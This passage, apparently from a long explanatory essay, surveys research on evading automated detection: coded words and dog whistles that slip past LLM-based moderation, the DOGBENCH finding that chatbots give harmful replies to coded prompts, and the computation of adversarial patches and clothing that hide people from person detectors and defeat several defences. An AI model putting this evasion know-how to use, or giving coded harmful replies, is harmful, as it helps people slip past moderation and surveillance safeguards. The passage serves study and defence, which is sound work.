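Now let s measure how strongly part of a camera image resembles a person, and let a car detect a pedestrian whenever s is above t. To escape detection, the pedestrian would have to lower s, just as the writer did. But being missed by a car is a loss, so g is negative, say −1. Dropping below the threshold would leave the pedestrian with −1 − c(s − t)², which is less than zero at any distance. The condition for adapting, c(s − t)² < g, therefore has no solution, since c is positive and the left side can't be negative.

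Even if disguise took no effort, pedestrians would have no reason to use it against a car's detection system, because they risk being hit if the car misses them. Some people wear dark coats that make them harder to detect at night, but they choose them for other reasons and won't buy a different coat because a manufacturer has adjusted its detection threshold. Lowering the threshold will make the car detect more pedestrians and brake needlessly more often, and engineers can estimate both effects from recorded scenes without predicting how pedestrians will respond.

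A pedestrian who adapts by putting on a reflective jacket makes the classifier more accurate. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, observe that most earlier models assume people always want a positive result, as loan applicants do. Their broader model allows for other aims, including cases in which users' goals match the system's. They were surprised to find that even in those cases, a standard family of training objectives is poorly suited to strategic inputs. Adaptation therefore still matters for training where it occurs, even when interests are aligned, although a pedestrian who doesn't know how the detector works has little to adapt to.

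The sign of g depends on the person's situation, not on the technology. For someone hiding from a surveillance camera, g is positive, and the only limit is the money and effort it takes to make and wear something that works.

### A model of moderation without true labels

Spam filters and credit scores can be checked against facts, such as whether a borrower repaid. In *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025) argue that social media posts have no such ground-truth labels, so accuracy is not well defined for them. They instead aim to stop people from distorting what they meant to say in order to follow a harmful trend, and to remove as little content as possible.

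In their model, x is a list of numbers describing the post someone originally wanted to write, and z describes the post they publish. The vector e points in the direction of the trend, for example towards election misinformation. Following the trend brings attention, but departing from one's own intention has a cost, so the writer's utility is

u(z) = z·e − c‖z − x‖² if the filter lets z through, and −c‖z − x‖² if it doesn't.

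The first term grows steadily as the post moves along the trend, while the second grows with the square of the distance from the original. Without a filter, the writer's best post is x + e/(2c), so writers who least mind departing from their own views move furthest from them. If the filter blocks that post, a writer whose original was acceptable publishes the nearest version the filter allows. A writer whose original was over the limit either tones it down to the limit or lets it be filtered out, whichever leaves them better off.

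Distortion is the squared distance between the original and the published post. With a single feature, e = 1 and c = 1, a writer whose original post is at 0.2 would like to publish at 0.7. Whether the writer does so depends on the filter's limit.

| Filter's limit | Published post | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Not counted, because the original was over the limit |

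A limit of 0.3 keeps this writer close to what they originally meant, but it would also block anyone whose original post was at 0.4. The model's best filter therefore runs through a dense part of the range, where many people are just inside it and are influenced by it. Ahmadi and colleagues show this with posts spread evenly over a disc. As they move the boundary from one side to the other, the filter lets through more posts, while the distortion it prevents first rises and then falls.

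To protect expression, the model caps the share of people whose preferred post, the one at x + e/(2c), the filter would block. This conflicts directly with reducing distortion. A filter reduces someone's distortion only if it blocks their preferred post, so everyone whose distortion it reduces also counts towards the cap. Whether the filter saved the writer at 0.2 from a bad influence or prevented them from speaking depends on which post we take to be what they really wanted to say, the original or the preferred one, and the model gives no way to decide.

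Finding the best filter under such a cap is NP-hard even when the boundary is a straight line. The researchers offer an approximate method and test it on 500 artificial posts, drawn at random from clusters of points. The results showed the expected trade-off, but the test included no real posts, writers or trends.

Their remark about ground truth is too sweeping for some posts. The Oversight Board could apply Meta's definition to the monkey emoji and conclude that the post violated it. The remark fits borderline cases better, such as posts containing slurs that members of the targeted group could not agree on. Even if the labels are dropped in those cases, someone still has to judge which trend is harmful and how many people the filter may block, and both decisions affect which posts are removed.

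### What a coined word does to the model

Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the platform already knows the harmful trend and that a fixed set of features describes every post. These simplifications are reasonable for a well-known conspiracy theory with a settled vocabulary, but they fail when writers coin a word.

Suppose the forum whose users call a minority "teaspoons" has a filter that measures angry language, listed insults and mentions of minorities. A contemptuous post about "teaspoons" scores close to zero on all three, much like a post about cutlery. In the model, the writer has moved a long way from the original post, which takes a lot of effort, but in reality they only changed a noun. The filter needs another feature, the hostile use of "teaspoons", which nobody can add until they have noticed that use.

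A filter built on a language model doesn't need a new column for each new word, since it can represent any text with the same set of numbers. But those numbers depend on how people used words in the model's training data, so the filter will tend to place "teaspoons" near "forks" unless the rest of the post makes the meaning clear. A trend organised around the new word has the same problem, because the direction e has no reliable position in the old features either.

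Hardt and colleagues' model is more flexible because its inputs can be any possible messages, including ones with words that don't exist yet. But it still requires the platform to know how hard each change is for the user. A coined word gets easier to use over time. The first people to say "teaspoons" have to explain it or risk being misunderstood, while those who join later can use it with almost no effort. The model assigns each person a difficulty that doesn't depend on what others have done, so it leaves out how early users' effort makes the word easier for later ones.

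### Measuring the cost in readers

Fillies and colleagues tried to measure this cost. They argue that the more a writer disguises a message, the less likely a classifier is to detect it, but also the fewer people will understand it. They expect both to follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve which in this case starts high, drops steeply and levels off near zero. The share of readers who still understand a message with an amount of disguise d is approximately

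U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))),

where α sets how steep the drop is and β is the point at which half the readers are lost (the e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). The researchers call the level beyond which most readers can no longer follow most of the content the majority understandable modulation. If D(d) is the chance of detection, a writer who wants the largest audience should choose the d that makes U(d) × (1 − D(d)) as large as possible.

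To test this, they wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, such as a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen, and checked that GPT-4o recognised them all as misinformation. They asked the model which words mattered most to its decision. A researcher then altered between one and five of these words in each sentence, starting with the most important, in seven ways. This produced 700 altered sentences.

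Seven language models decided whether each altered sentence contained misinformation and, as a proxy for human understanding, tried to recover its original words. The table gives the number of altered words at which GPT-4o-mini's fitted rate for each task fell to half.

| Type of change | Detection halves at | Understanding halves at |
|---|---|---|
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
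| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Spelling that makes another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Sound-alike spelling | Not within five words | Not within five words |
| Spelling that makes no real word | Not within five words | Not within five words |

Code words were the quickest way to evade detection, but in all seven models they halved understanding before they halved detection. After a single code word, GPT-4o-mini could recover the original in only 40% of cases, but on the fitted curve it would still detect about 93% of such sentences as misinformation. If the two results are independent, only about 3% of the sentences would be both undetected and understood.

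The figure of 2.7 is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives 3.7 for the same model and task. The lower number fits better with the paper's finding that 80% of the sentences escaped detection with four code words. If detection had fallen to half only at 3.7 code words, far fewer sentences should have escaped at four.

Ordinary respelling, such as replacing letters with digits, had the opposite problem. The model could nearly always recover the word, so it usually detected the misinformation too. It still flagged more than 80% of these sentences when five words were altered. This fits the idea that writers can't both conceal a message and keep it clear.

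Spellings that turn a word into another real word fit the general claim by Fillies and colleagues less well. In four of the seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, it took fewer of these changes to halve detection than to halve understanding. On GPT-4o-mini's curves, roughly a quarter of the sentences with four such changes would be both undetected and understood, compared with 3% for a single code word. Fillies and colleagues suggest that the altered words disrupt the patterns a detector relies on but keep enough of their form for a reader to recover the originals. Their general claim still holds as a tendency, since detection fell significantly as disguise increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of change, and understanding in 33.

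### Models in place of readers

The study's biggest weakness is that no people read the sentences. Someone scrolling quickly through a feed might not stop to decode a respelled word that a language model recovers easily, or might understand a joke that a model misses.

Recovering the original words is also a stricter test than understanding a message. The researchers counted a sentence as understood only if the recovered words were at least 95% similar to the originals. But a reader can fully understand a good paraphrase without guessing which words it replaced, which probably explains why paraphrase appears to destroy understanding after less than one altered word. This is less of a problem for code words, because a reader who can't name the word behind the code has usually missed the meaning too.

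The problem affects the paper's suggestion that moderation benefits when writers move from loose methods such as paraphrase to more formal ones such as abbreviations. Fillies and colleagues say the more formal methods are easier to detect and harder for the public to understand, but their estimates don't support this. Abbreviations were easier to recover than paraphrases in all seven models, and in four of them it took fewer abbreviations than paraphrased words to halve detection.

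The sentences covered one topic in one language, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested hate speech. A single code word might hide much more in an insult, which may depend on only one word, than in a false claim about masks, which contains several words that identify the subject. Each curve rests on just six levels of disguise, from zero to five altered words. The researchers also started with the words that GPT-4o relied on most, which probably made evasion look easier than it would be for a writer who didn't know which words to change.

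### Why shared background moves the curve

The models received each code word without any introduction, as a newcomer to a forum would. Regular members would do much better. Fillies and colleagues use the linguistic term "common ground" for the knowledge that people in a conversation share and know they share. The more common ground a group has, the more disguise its members can cope with, which increases β and moves the whole curve for understanding to the right.

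Four code words got 80% of the sentences past GPT-4o-mini, but an outsider would understand almost nothing in them. Readers who already knew the code would understand nearly all of the sentences that got through. A sentence that works poorly for reaching the public can therefore still be an excellent way to reach people who have used the words for months.

How far writers can depart from ordinary language depends on who they need to understand them. Someone trying to spread misinformation as widely as possible can't depart far, because strangers have to understand it. The Chinese-speaking restaurant reviewers and people who use dog whistles don't have this problem, because they need only a particular group to understand them.

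A group that wants to grow has to explain its code to newcomers, who can include moderators. Once a platform learns the word and updates its classifier, the detection curve also moves to the right, and the writers need more disguise or a new word to get the same result. They therefore gain more from a code the longer it circulates before the platform finds it.

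## How new code words are found

To keep up with writers, a platform has to find coded expressions that nobody has listed yet. It then has to distinguish posts that use an expression as code from posts that use it in the ordinary way, which researchers call disambiguation. A coinage with no other meaning needs little disambiguation, but a word like "teaspoons" needs more because it also appears in recipes.

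Much of the research on both tasks relies on the glossary from *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023). It lists 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, gathered from academic work, journalism and wikis. It covers over 1,000 variant forms and gives each term's hidden meaning, the kind of speaker who uses it and a real example.

### Searching outwards from known codes

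Researchers usually look for new code words by starting from known ones, which they call seeds. A program such as Word2Vec processes a large collection of posts and gives each word an embedding, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The words with embeddings closest to a seed's are candidates. For example, if forum users who once wrote "teaspoons are ruining this town" now write "Tuesdays are ruining this town", the embeddings of "teaspoons" and "Tuesdays" should be close together.

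*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tests how well such searches work. Its benchmark, FETCH!, gives a program a collection of posts and a fifth of the dog whistles known to occur in it, then counts how many of the rest the program finds. The researchers used about 16,000 Reddit posts that all contain a dog whistle, about 300,000 posts from Gab (a social network popular with the far right), and 7 million tweets, of which 1 million contain a listed term.

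The score combines precision P, the share of a program's suggestions that are on the list, with recall R, the share of the remaining terms that it finds:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

This version of the F-score gives precision more weight, because a person has to check every suggestion.

Sasse and colleagues also built their own system, EarShot, which compares whole posts instead of single words. A sentence-embedding model turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every post containing a seed, EarShot retrieves the most similar other post, which may express the same idea in different words. In one version, a language model then identifies any dog whistles in the retrieved posts. In a version that is cheaper to run, a classifier or language model discards the posts that look harmless, and a keyword extractor picks out the most prominent words in the rest.

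| Collection | Best earlier method | EarShot with keyword extraction | EarShot with a language model naming the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.91 | 14.55 | 23.29 |
| Gab | 1.86 | 5.70 | 3.52 |
| Twitter | 2.47 | 4.63 | 1.17 |

The table gives the best F₀.₅ scores out of 100. Sasse and colleagues write that all the earlier methods score below 5 and that EarShot improves scores by 2 to 20 points, but in their detailed results, Word2Vec scores 5.91 on Reddit and the improvements are about 2 to 17 points.

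EarShot did best on Reddit, where every post contains a dog whistle. Its results on Twitter would not be much use to a platform. The version that names terms with a language model found 60% of them, but a moderator would have had to read more than a hundred suggestions for each correct one. With keyword extraction, one suggestion in ten was correct, but EarShot found only 1.5% of the terms.

EarShot used small language models that other researchers could run cheaply, so newer models might do better. Adding a description of how codes work to the prompts might also help, as it did in *Beyond Surface Forms*.

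### Why old lists lead back to old codes

A search that starts from known code words mostly finds related ones. On Twitter, Word2Vec mainly returned variants of the known words, because a respelled word appears in almost the same sentences as the original. A search starting from "teaspoons" may find "Tuesdays", but it will probably miss a number that forum members add to their usernames, or a code for a group that none of the known words refer to.

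EarShot made some more distant connections, but its filter for hateful posts introduced another bias. On Gab, it mostly returned open slurs, while Word2Vec found subtler codes. None of the systems found emoji codes, and they tended to miss recent coinages and everyday names such as "Federal Reserve", which some antisemites use as a code.

Asking a language model for codes directly has a similar drawback. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early language model, for examples of dog whistles, it produced 69% of the terms in their glossary from formal settings such as politics, but only 13% of the informal terms from the internet. They suggest it may have memorised articles exposing particular expressions. If so, a model is most likely to produce a code after journalists have explained it.

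An incomplete list also distorts the scores, because FETCH! counts any suggestion that isn't on the list as wrong. A system that found a real but unrecorded code would lose points. Language models may also have seen the public glossary in training, which would raise their scores. The seeds are a random selection, not the oldest terms, so the benchmark doesn't show whether past codes lead to later ones.

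Researchers can instead start from the people who use the codes. De Kock (2024), in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, analysed over 4 million Reddit posts from 2018, mostly from anti-women communities. Her method places users and words in a shared embedding space, with users close to the words they use unusually often. It then clusters the users and scores each word by its relevance to the cluster that favours it most.

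The test was to rank 1,803 words so that the in-group terms came first. About half were in-group terms, according to earlier lists or two annotators, one a specialist on these communities. Searches that started from seed words had an average precision of 0.53 to 0.56, barely better than a random ranking at 0.52. De Kock thinks the seed lists may not have been varied enough. The best result, 0.77, came from dividing users into five clusters. Treating all users as one group reduced it to 0.63, which suggests that subgroups have their own vocabularies.

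The comparison may favour her method, because the annotators checked the top suggestions from her method and a statistical method, but not those from the seed searches. Her method considers only words that more than 20 people have used, so it misses code words that have only begun to spread. A high score shows only that a group favours a word, which may not be hateful.

### Deciding which uses are coded

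For *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Kruk, Marchini and colleagues searched Reddit and the records of the US Congress for terms from the glossary. They found about 7 million matches but could not tell which were coded. They gave GPT-4 a term, its hidden meaning and ten passages containing it, and asked it to separate the coded uses from the innocent ones. They repeated this three times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. A sample of 100,000 matches yielded 16,550 coded examples of 298 terms.

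In a preliminary test with 124 passages, GPT-4 was right about 96% of the time when it marked a use as coded. When the researchers checked 400 examples from the finished collection, 85% were correct. Some of the errors were codes with a different hidden meaning. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a code that presents Muslims in general as a threat, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Most of the remaining errors came from people who referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, such as a member of Congress criticising hostility to Muslims in the war on terror. A platform that removed posts like hers would punish people for objecting to the code.

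Keeping only consistent answers is a good way to collect reliable examples, but it misses some coded uses, and missing them matters more in moderation. Some newer models have a similar trade-off. When Wan and colleagues tested five models on Chinese reviews, Gemini-2.5-Flash found the largest share of the coded ones, while Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision.

The researchers also told GPT-4 the hidden meaning, which a moderator facing a new word wouldn't know. In a later study, *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise and define in-group words themselves. They collected 19.4 million posts from Incels, a misogynistic forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. Doctoral researchers who specialise in these groups labelled 3,050 words from each forum as in-group language or not.

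Llama 3.3, the best of seven language models, reached an F1 score (which weighs precision and recall equally) of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Incels users build many words from the same few parts, such as "-maxx" for improving something, and these words are easier to spot. Without the words containing the most common parts, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

The experts also graded definitions that Llama wrote. When the prompt contained only the word and a definition of in-group language, 44.7% of its definitions of Incels terms were correct. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word, 90.3% were correct. For Stormfront terms, 73.5% were correct with ten posts, hardly better than with one. The researchers think this is because Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is hard to infer from a sentence.

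A model can therefore often decode a word once someone has found it and supplied examples. Without examples, it can make serious mistakes. In one post, Llama took a slang term for suicide to mean forming a romantic relationship. Developers often remove toxic text from training data so that models won't reproduce it, and de Kock and colleagues argue that this also makes models worse at understanding such text. When they trained a smaller model on the forum posts, its score for judging how radical a text was rose by up to 5.2 points.

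Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, studied how chatbots respond when a prompt contains a code. For their benchmark, DOGBENCH, they inserted dog whistles from the glossary into 50 templates to make 11,150 prompts. In one template, the model is asked how it would join an online discussion of the term. For comparison, they put openly offensive terms into the same templates. Another language model scored the replies, and its scores matched human judgements in 92.6% of 500 cases. Across ten chatbots, 16.70% of the replies to coded prompts were harmful, compared with 3.83% of the replies to explicit ones. Requests for humour produced the most harmful replies, and larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

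This fourfold difference is hard to interpret. A reply to a coded prompt counted as harmful if it looked harmless but supported the hidden meaning, and the scale for explicit prompts had no such category. Many of the templates also don't make clear which meaning the user intends, so a chatbot that took the term literally might fail for giving a reasonable answer. The chatbots included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have replaced.

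An earlier experiment by Mendelsohn and colleagues avoids the problem of unclear intent by using 237 templates for plainly hateful sentences. They filled in the templates with either the ordinary name of a group or a dog whistle for it. Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, rated the versions with dog whistles as less toxic on average.

### When most uses are innocent

Suppose people on a platform use a word 10,000 times in a month, and 2% of those uses are coded. The platform can ban the word or use a classifier that catches 80% of the coded uses and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones.

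| Method | Coded uses caught | Innocent uses caught | Share of catches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Classifier | 160 | 490 | 25% |

The classifier judges almost 95% of the posts correctly, yet three-quarters of its flags are wrong. If p is the share of uses that are coded, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

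On a forum where half the uses are coded, 94% of the same classifier's flags would be right. High precision on a test set with equal numbers of coded and innocent posts is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier will do on a large platform. For half the flags to be right on the large platform, with recall unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6%.

The classifier can still cut the number of posts reviewers have to check from 10,000 to 650, and those 650 would include 160 of the 200 coded uses.

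A code's meaning is also harder to work out when coded uses are rare. Ten posts picked at random from the 10,000 have an 82% chance of containing no coded use. Even on an extremist forum, de Kock and colleagues found that all ten example posts for one word with a transphobic meaning were about actual helicopters.

### Who can recognise a code

Reviewers without special knowledge will miss many coded uses of words. Kruk and colleagues asked 62 online workers to judge sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The workers correctly judged whether one was present 66.8% of the time and chose the right definition from a list 47.3% of the time. All four language models in the study did better, and the best chose the right definition 73.5% of the time when its prompt included worked examples.

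Specialists know a movement's history and the books and slogans its members allude to. *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation*, an article in The Conversation, describes a project at American University in which trained researchers started with 46 antisemitic terms from a Jewish organisation's glossary and identified 24 more. The team is also developing software that looks for distinctive words and compares the text around them with the text around known terms. This search probably favours familiar kinds of code, but the researchers can widen it by adding terms they have found themselves.

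The expertise needed to recognise a code depends on the code. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) examined 13,780 Reddit posts about climate change that scored highly on a measure of evasion. They conclude that general readers can recognise euphemistic labels, so teaching users about them helps. They also conclude that posts that misuse scientific jargon need reviewers who know the subject.

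Members of the targeted group know how people in the group normally talk. The glossary includes a Yiddish word and an expression from African American English that hostile outsiders took over. A reviewer who knows these terms only as dog whistles may flag people from the communities where they originated for using them in the ordinary way.

Members of a group may disagree about whether a post is hate speech, as Chance and colleagues showed in their study of slurs. It may be easier to agree on whether a word is typical of a particular forum. When de Kock and colleagues had two people label 50 words from each of two forums, agreement was 0.76 for one forum and 0.79 for the other, where 1 is perfect. Experts can then establish what a word means to the people who use it, even if nobody can settle whether a given post should be removed.

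The people who know a code best are the ones who use it, and they have little reason to explain it to outsiders.

### Publishing a decoded term

Publishing a code's meaning helps moderators, but it also alerts the code's users that they need a new one. In the 1988 US presidential election, an advertisement supporting George Bush featured Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on temporary release. Critics soon called it racist. In Congress, the speakers who mentioned Horton were at first very conservative, but more liberal speakers quickly began to mention him too. According to Mendelsohn and colleagues, his name no longer worked as a dog whistle.

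Moderators still gain something when writers abandon a code, because readers have to learn the replacement. Other codes spread. "Cultural Marxism" originated in an antisemitic belief about Jewish intellectuals, as The Conversation explains, but is now used much more widely. As more people pick up an expression without knowing its hidden meaning, a smaller share of its uses are coded, and more of a classifier's flags will be wrong.

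People can also misuse a published list. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that their glossary would make a poor blocklist, because the innocent meaning of many terms may be more common than the coded one. They add that people living under authoritarian governments write in code to avoid censorship, and a censor could use the same detection methods against them.

Researchers have dealt with these risks differently. The glossary is public and its compilers invite additions, but de Kock and colleagues share their data only with verified researchers who agree to use it responsibly. Restricting access gives writers less warning and makes it less likely that a future model will have trained on a test's answers. But outsiders can't correct a restricted list, and a term may stay on it after its meaning has changed, as the Kenyan word did on Meta's list of slurs.

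## Adversarial patches and why the wearer is still a pedestrian

Writers find a working code by trial and error, and have to start again once moderators learn it. Researchers use a program to design the printed patterns that hide people from vision models. They take a model whose inner workings they can inspect, and the program adjusts the pattern's colours until the model no longer detects the person behind it. Much of this work concerns surveillance cameras or military drones.

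### How a program computes a patch

A person detector proposes many rectangular boxes in an image and scores each one for how likely it is to contain a person. It reports the boxes that score above a threshold. A single high-scoring box is enough to reveal someone, so the program has to bring down the highest score, not the average one. In simplified form, it looks for the pattern p with the smallest value of

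L(p) = average over x and t of [max s(x, t(p))] + αN(p) + βV(p).

Here x is a photograph of a person, and t is a random change in how the pattern looks, such as a rotation, dimmer light or a fold in the cloth. The program applies the change, pastes the result t(p) onto the person and reads off max s, the highest "person" score of any box. N(p) penalises colours that a printer can't produce by adding up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable one. V(p) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns over speckled ones whose detail would be lost in printing and filming. The weights α and β set how much the two penalties count.

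Averaging over t gives the pattern a chance of working outside the computer. Suppose a detector's threshold is 0.4. Pattern A lowers the highest score to 0.05 when the wearer faces the camera, but leaves it at 0.9 when they turn slightly. Pattern B lowers it to 0.3 in both positions. A program that considered only the frontal view would choose A, and the detector would find the wearer when they turned. Averaged over both views, A scores 0.475 and B scores 0.3, so a program that minimizes the average chooses B, which keeps the wearer hidden in both positions.

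Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied this method to people. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look much the same, whereas people differ in size, clothing and posture. The researchers computed a patch about 40 cm square to hide people from YOLOv2, a widely used detector. When they pasted it into photographs, the detector found only 26.46% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87.14%, so the computed patch did not work mainly by covering part of the body.

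Their best version lowered the detector's score for whether any object was present. When they lowered only the score for the class "person", the detector still found 77.58% of the people. One version that lowered both scores together came to resemble a teddy bear, another of the detector's classes. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed patch. They judged that it worked quite well when held in the right place, but gave no success rate.

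The main obstacle for Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* was that a shirt creases as its wearer walks, whereas a patch on cardboard stays flat. To measure the creasing, they filmed people moving in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked how the corners of the squares shifted. They then added these distortions to the random changes used in calculating the patch. In digital tests, YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 74% of video frames, compared with 48% when the calculation left out the folds.

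### From the screen to a printed shirt

Printing the pattern on a T-shirt reduced its success against YOLOv2 from 74% to 57% of frames, and against Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, from 61% to 47%. In both cases the pattern lost about 23% of its on-screen success. That is a moderate loss, but the researchers had designed the pattern for cloth. A patch made by the 2019 method worked in only 18% of frames when printed on a T-shirt.

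Even if a detector misses the wearer in 57% of frames, it detects them in the other 43%, and a surveillance system that raises an alarm at the first detection needs only one of those. If frames were independent, the detector would miss the wearer in ten consecutive frames only about 0.4% of the time. The real chance is higher because someone who faces the camera in one frame usually does so in the next.

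The T-shirt worked well when the camera was within about 20 degrees of straight on and up to 4 metres away. At 30 degrees its success dropped sharply, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Sitting down, which hides part of the shirt, reduced success to 32%. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) covered whole garments with a repeating pattern so that some of it faces the camera from any side. Most of the stronger results since then come from clothes of this kind.

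Distance is harder to overcome, and researchers often test at distances too short to show much about how a patch would perform in traffic. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report high success rates for a printed patch called TriPatch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and describe the last as far range. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second, so it would need to detect the pedestrian and brake from much farther away.

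Some of a patch's measured effect may not come from its computed pattern. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, compared computed patches with plain black and white squares on a stop sign in front of a small test car. At 0.3 metres, large computed patches lowered the detector's confidence by about 0.35 from a baseline of 0.78, and plain squares of the same size lowered it by about 0.25. At 0.6 metres, the black square lowered confidence more than any of the computed patches, and at 0.9 metres the computed patches had almost no effect. Anyone who reports that a patch hides a person should therefore also report the effect of a blank one.

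### When the attacker doesn't know the model

In all the calculations so far, the program could read the detector's scores and trace how each pixel affected them. Someone who wants to hide from a particular camera rarely has this access. They can only compute a pattern against a detector they do have and hope that it also works on the camera's detector, an effect researchers call transfer.

The table compares transfer in digital tests. Two studies report how often the detector missed the wearer, so a higher figure means a better disguise. The other two report average precision, a score that combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. These studies set the score at 100% for the same images without a patch, so a lower figure means a better disguise.

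| Pattern | Computed on | Against the same detector | Against other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt, Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN | Missed in 74% or 61% of frames | Missed in 10–13% |
| Patch, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* | YOLOv2 | Precision 16% | Precision 34–78% |
| TriPatch, Yan and colleagues | Eight detectors, one at a time | Precision 1–28% | Precision below 45% |
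| VFACamou clothing | Faster R-CNN | Missed in 93% of images | Missed in 40–96% |
| VFACamou clothing | YOLOv8 | Missed in 67% of images | Missed in 14–79% |

The second row comes from *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which builds patches from larger blocks of colour so that they still work when their scale changes. The last two rows come from *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents camouflage designed to hide soldiers from drones.

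Transfer between detectors has clearly improved since 2019, but it remains unpredictable. The VFACamou clothing computed on Faster R-CNN did slightly better against Mask R-CNN, a close relative, than against Faster R-CNN itself. The version computed on YOLOv8 hid the wearer from YOLOv9, a later detector in the same series, only 14% of the time. The TriPatch results look the most worrying for pedestrian detection. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which detector in each pair was under attack, but the limit of 45% holds in either case.

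The obvious way to make a patch work on detectors it wasn't designed for is to compute it against several detectors at once. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on a third detector, SSD. SSD's average precision across all kinds of object, not just people, was 32% with their patch and 57% with a plain grey one. Including SSD in the calculation lowered its precision only slightly further, to 31%.

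All of these transfer figures come from digital tests. In the study of colour blocks, the results of physical tests against unfamiliar detectors "were not good enough to be reported". The patches also failed with real people in most of the positions and rotations tested, even against the detector they were made for. Physical conditions and an unknown model each weaken a patch, and the two losses add up. None of these patterns can reliably hide a person from an unknown camera, but an operator who needs to detect everyone still has to account for them.

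### One set of clothes against nine defences

Engineers have proposed many ways to protect detectors. Some filter the image before detection, looking for the dense detail typical of patches. Others limit unusually strong signals inside the network, or train the detector on deliberately altered images. Most researchers had tested these defences on patches of a fixed, fairly small size. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on full sets of adversarial clothing.

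The researchers printed shirts and trousers, filmed two actors turning on the spot 4 metres from the camera, and counted the images in which Faster R-CNN missed the wearer. They computed the pattern for one set of clothes against the undefended detector, and the pattern for another set against three versions of the detector at once: the undefended one, one trained on altered images, and one that limits strong internal signals.

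| Defence | Missed, clothes made for the undefended detector | Missed, clothes made for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Training on altered images | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Filtering out regions of dense detail | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Damping sharp changes of colour | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Adding a computed frame to the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Painting over regions of dense detail | 78.9% | 87.5% |
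| Limiting strong internal signals | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The other three defences failed against both sets, and the detector missed the wearer in more than 92% of images. Two of these defences try to locate a patch, and they gave the same results as no defence. Apparently they had learned to look for a patch on a person and did not recognise one that covered the person completely.

The first column shows that a defence can work well against someone who doesn't know about it. Training on altered images reduced misses from 96.1% to 5.5%. The second column is a better guide to what happens once attackers respond, as writers do when a platform changes its filter. Zhang and colleagues included only two of the nine defences in that calculation, yet the clothes also defeated the other seven. However, all the defended versions were based on Faster R-CNN, to which the researchers had full access, so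 the experiment doesn't show that the clothes would defeat unrelated detectors.

The same study shows that digital tests can mislead. In simulation, clothes made for the undefended detector also seemed to defeat the two simplest filters, which remove dense detail and damp sharp colour changes. The detector's average precision was below 2% with either filter. But when actors wore the printed clothes, the detector found the actors in about three-quarters of the images. The difference in measures probably explains only a small part of the gap. By contrast, the simulation overrated the defence that paints over suspicious regions, which was among the strongest in simulation but only fifth best on film.

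More recent clothing looks less conspicuous. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) assembles a camouflage pattern from small tiles and reports an average success rate of 86.2% across a range of detectors in digital tests. Adding a different kind of sensor doesn't necessarily prevent evasion. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that evaded detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras, in tests on 5,220 pairs of images. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) reports similar success against event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures.

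Someone who wears such clothes to avoid a surveillance camera may also be harder for a car to detect. This depends on how well the pattern works against the car's own system. All these experiments used research detectors, not commercial vehicles.

### Why the label stays fixed

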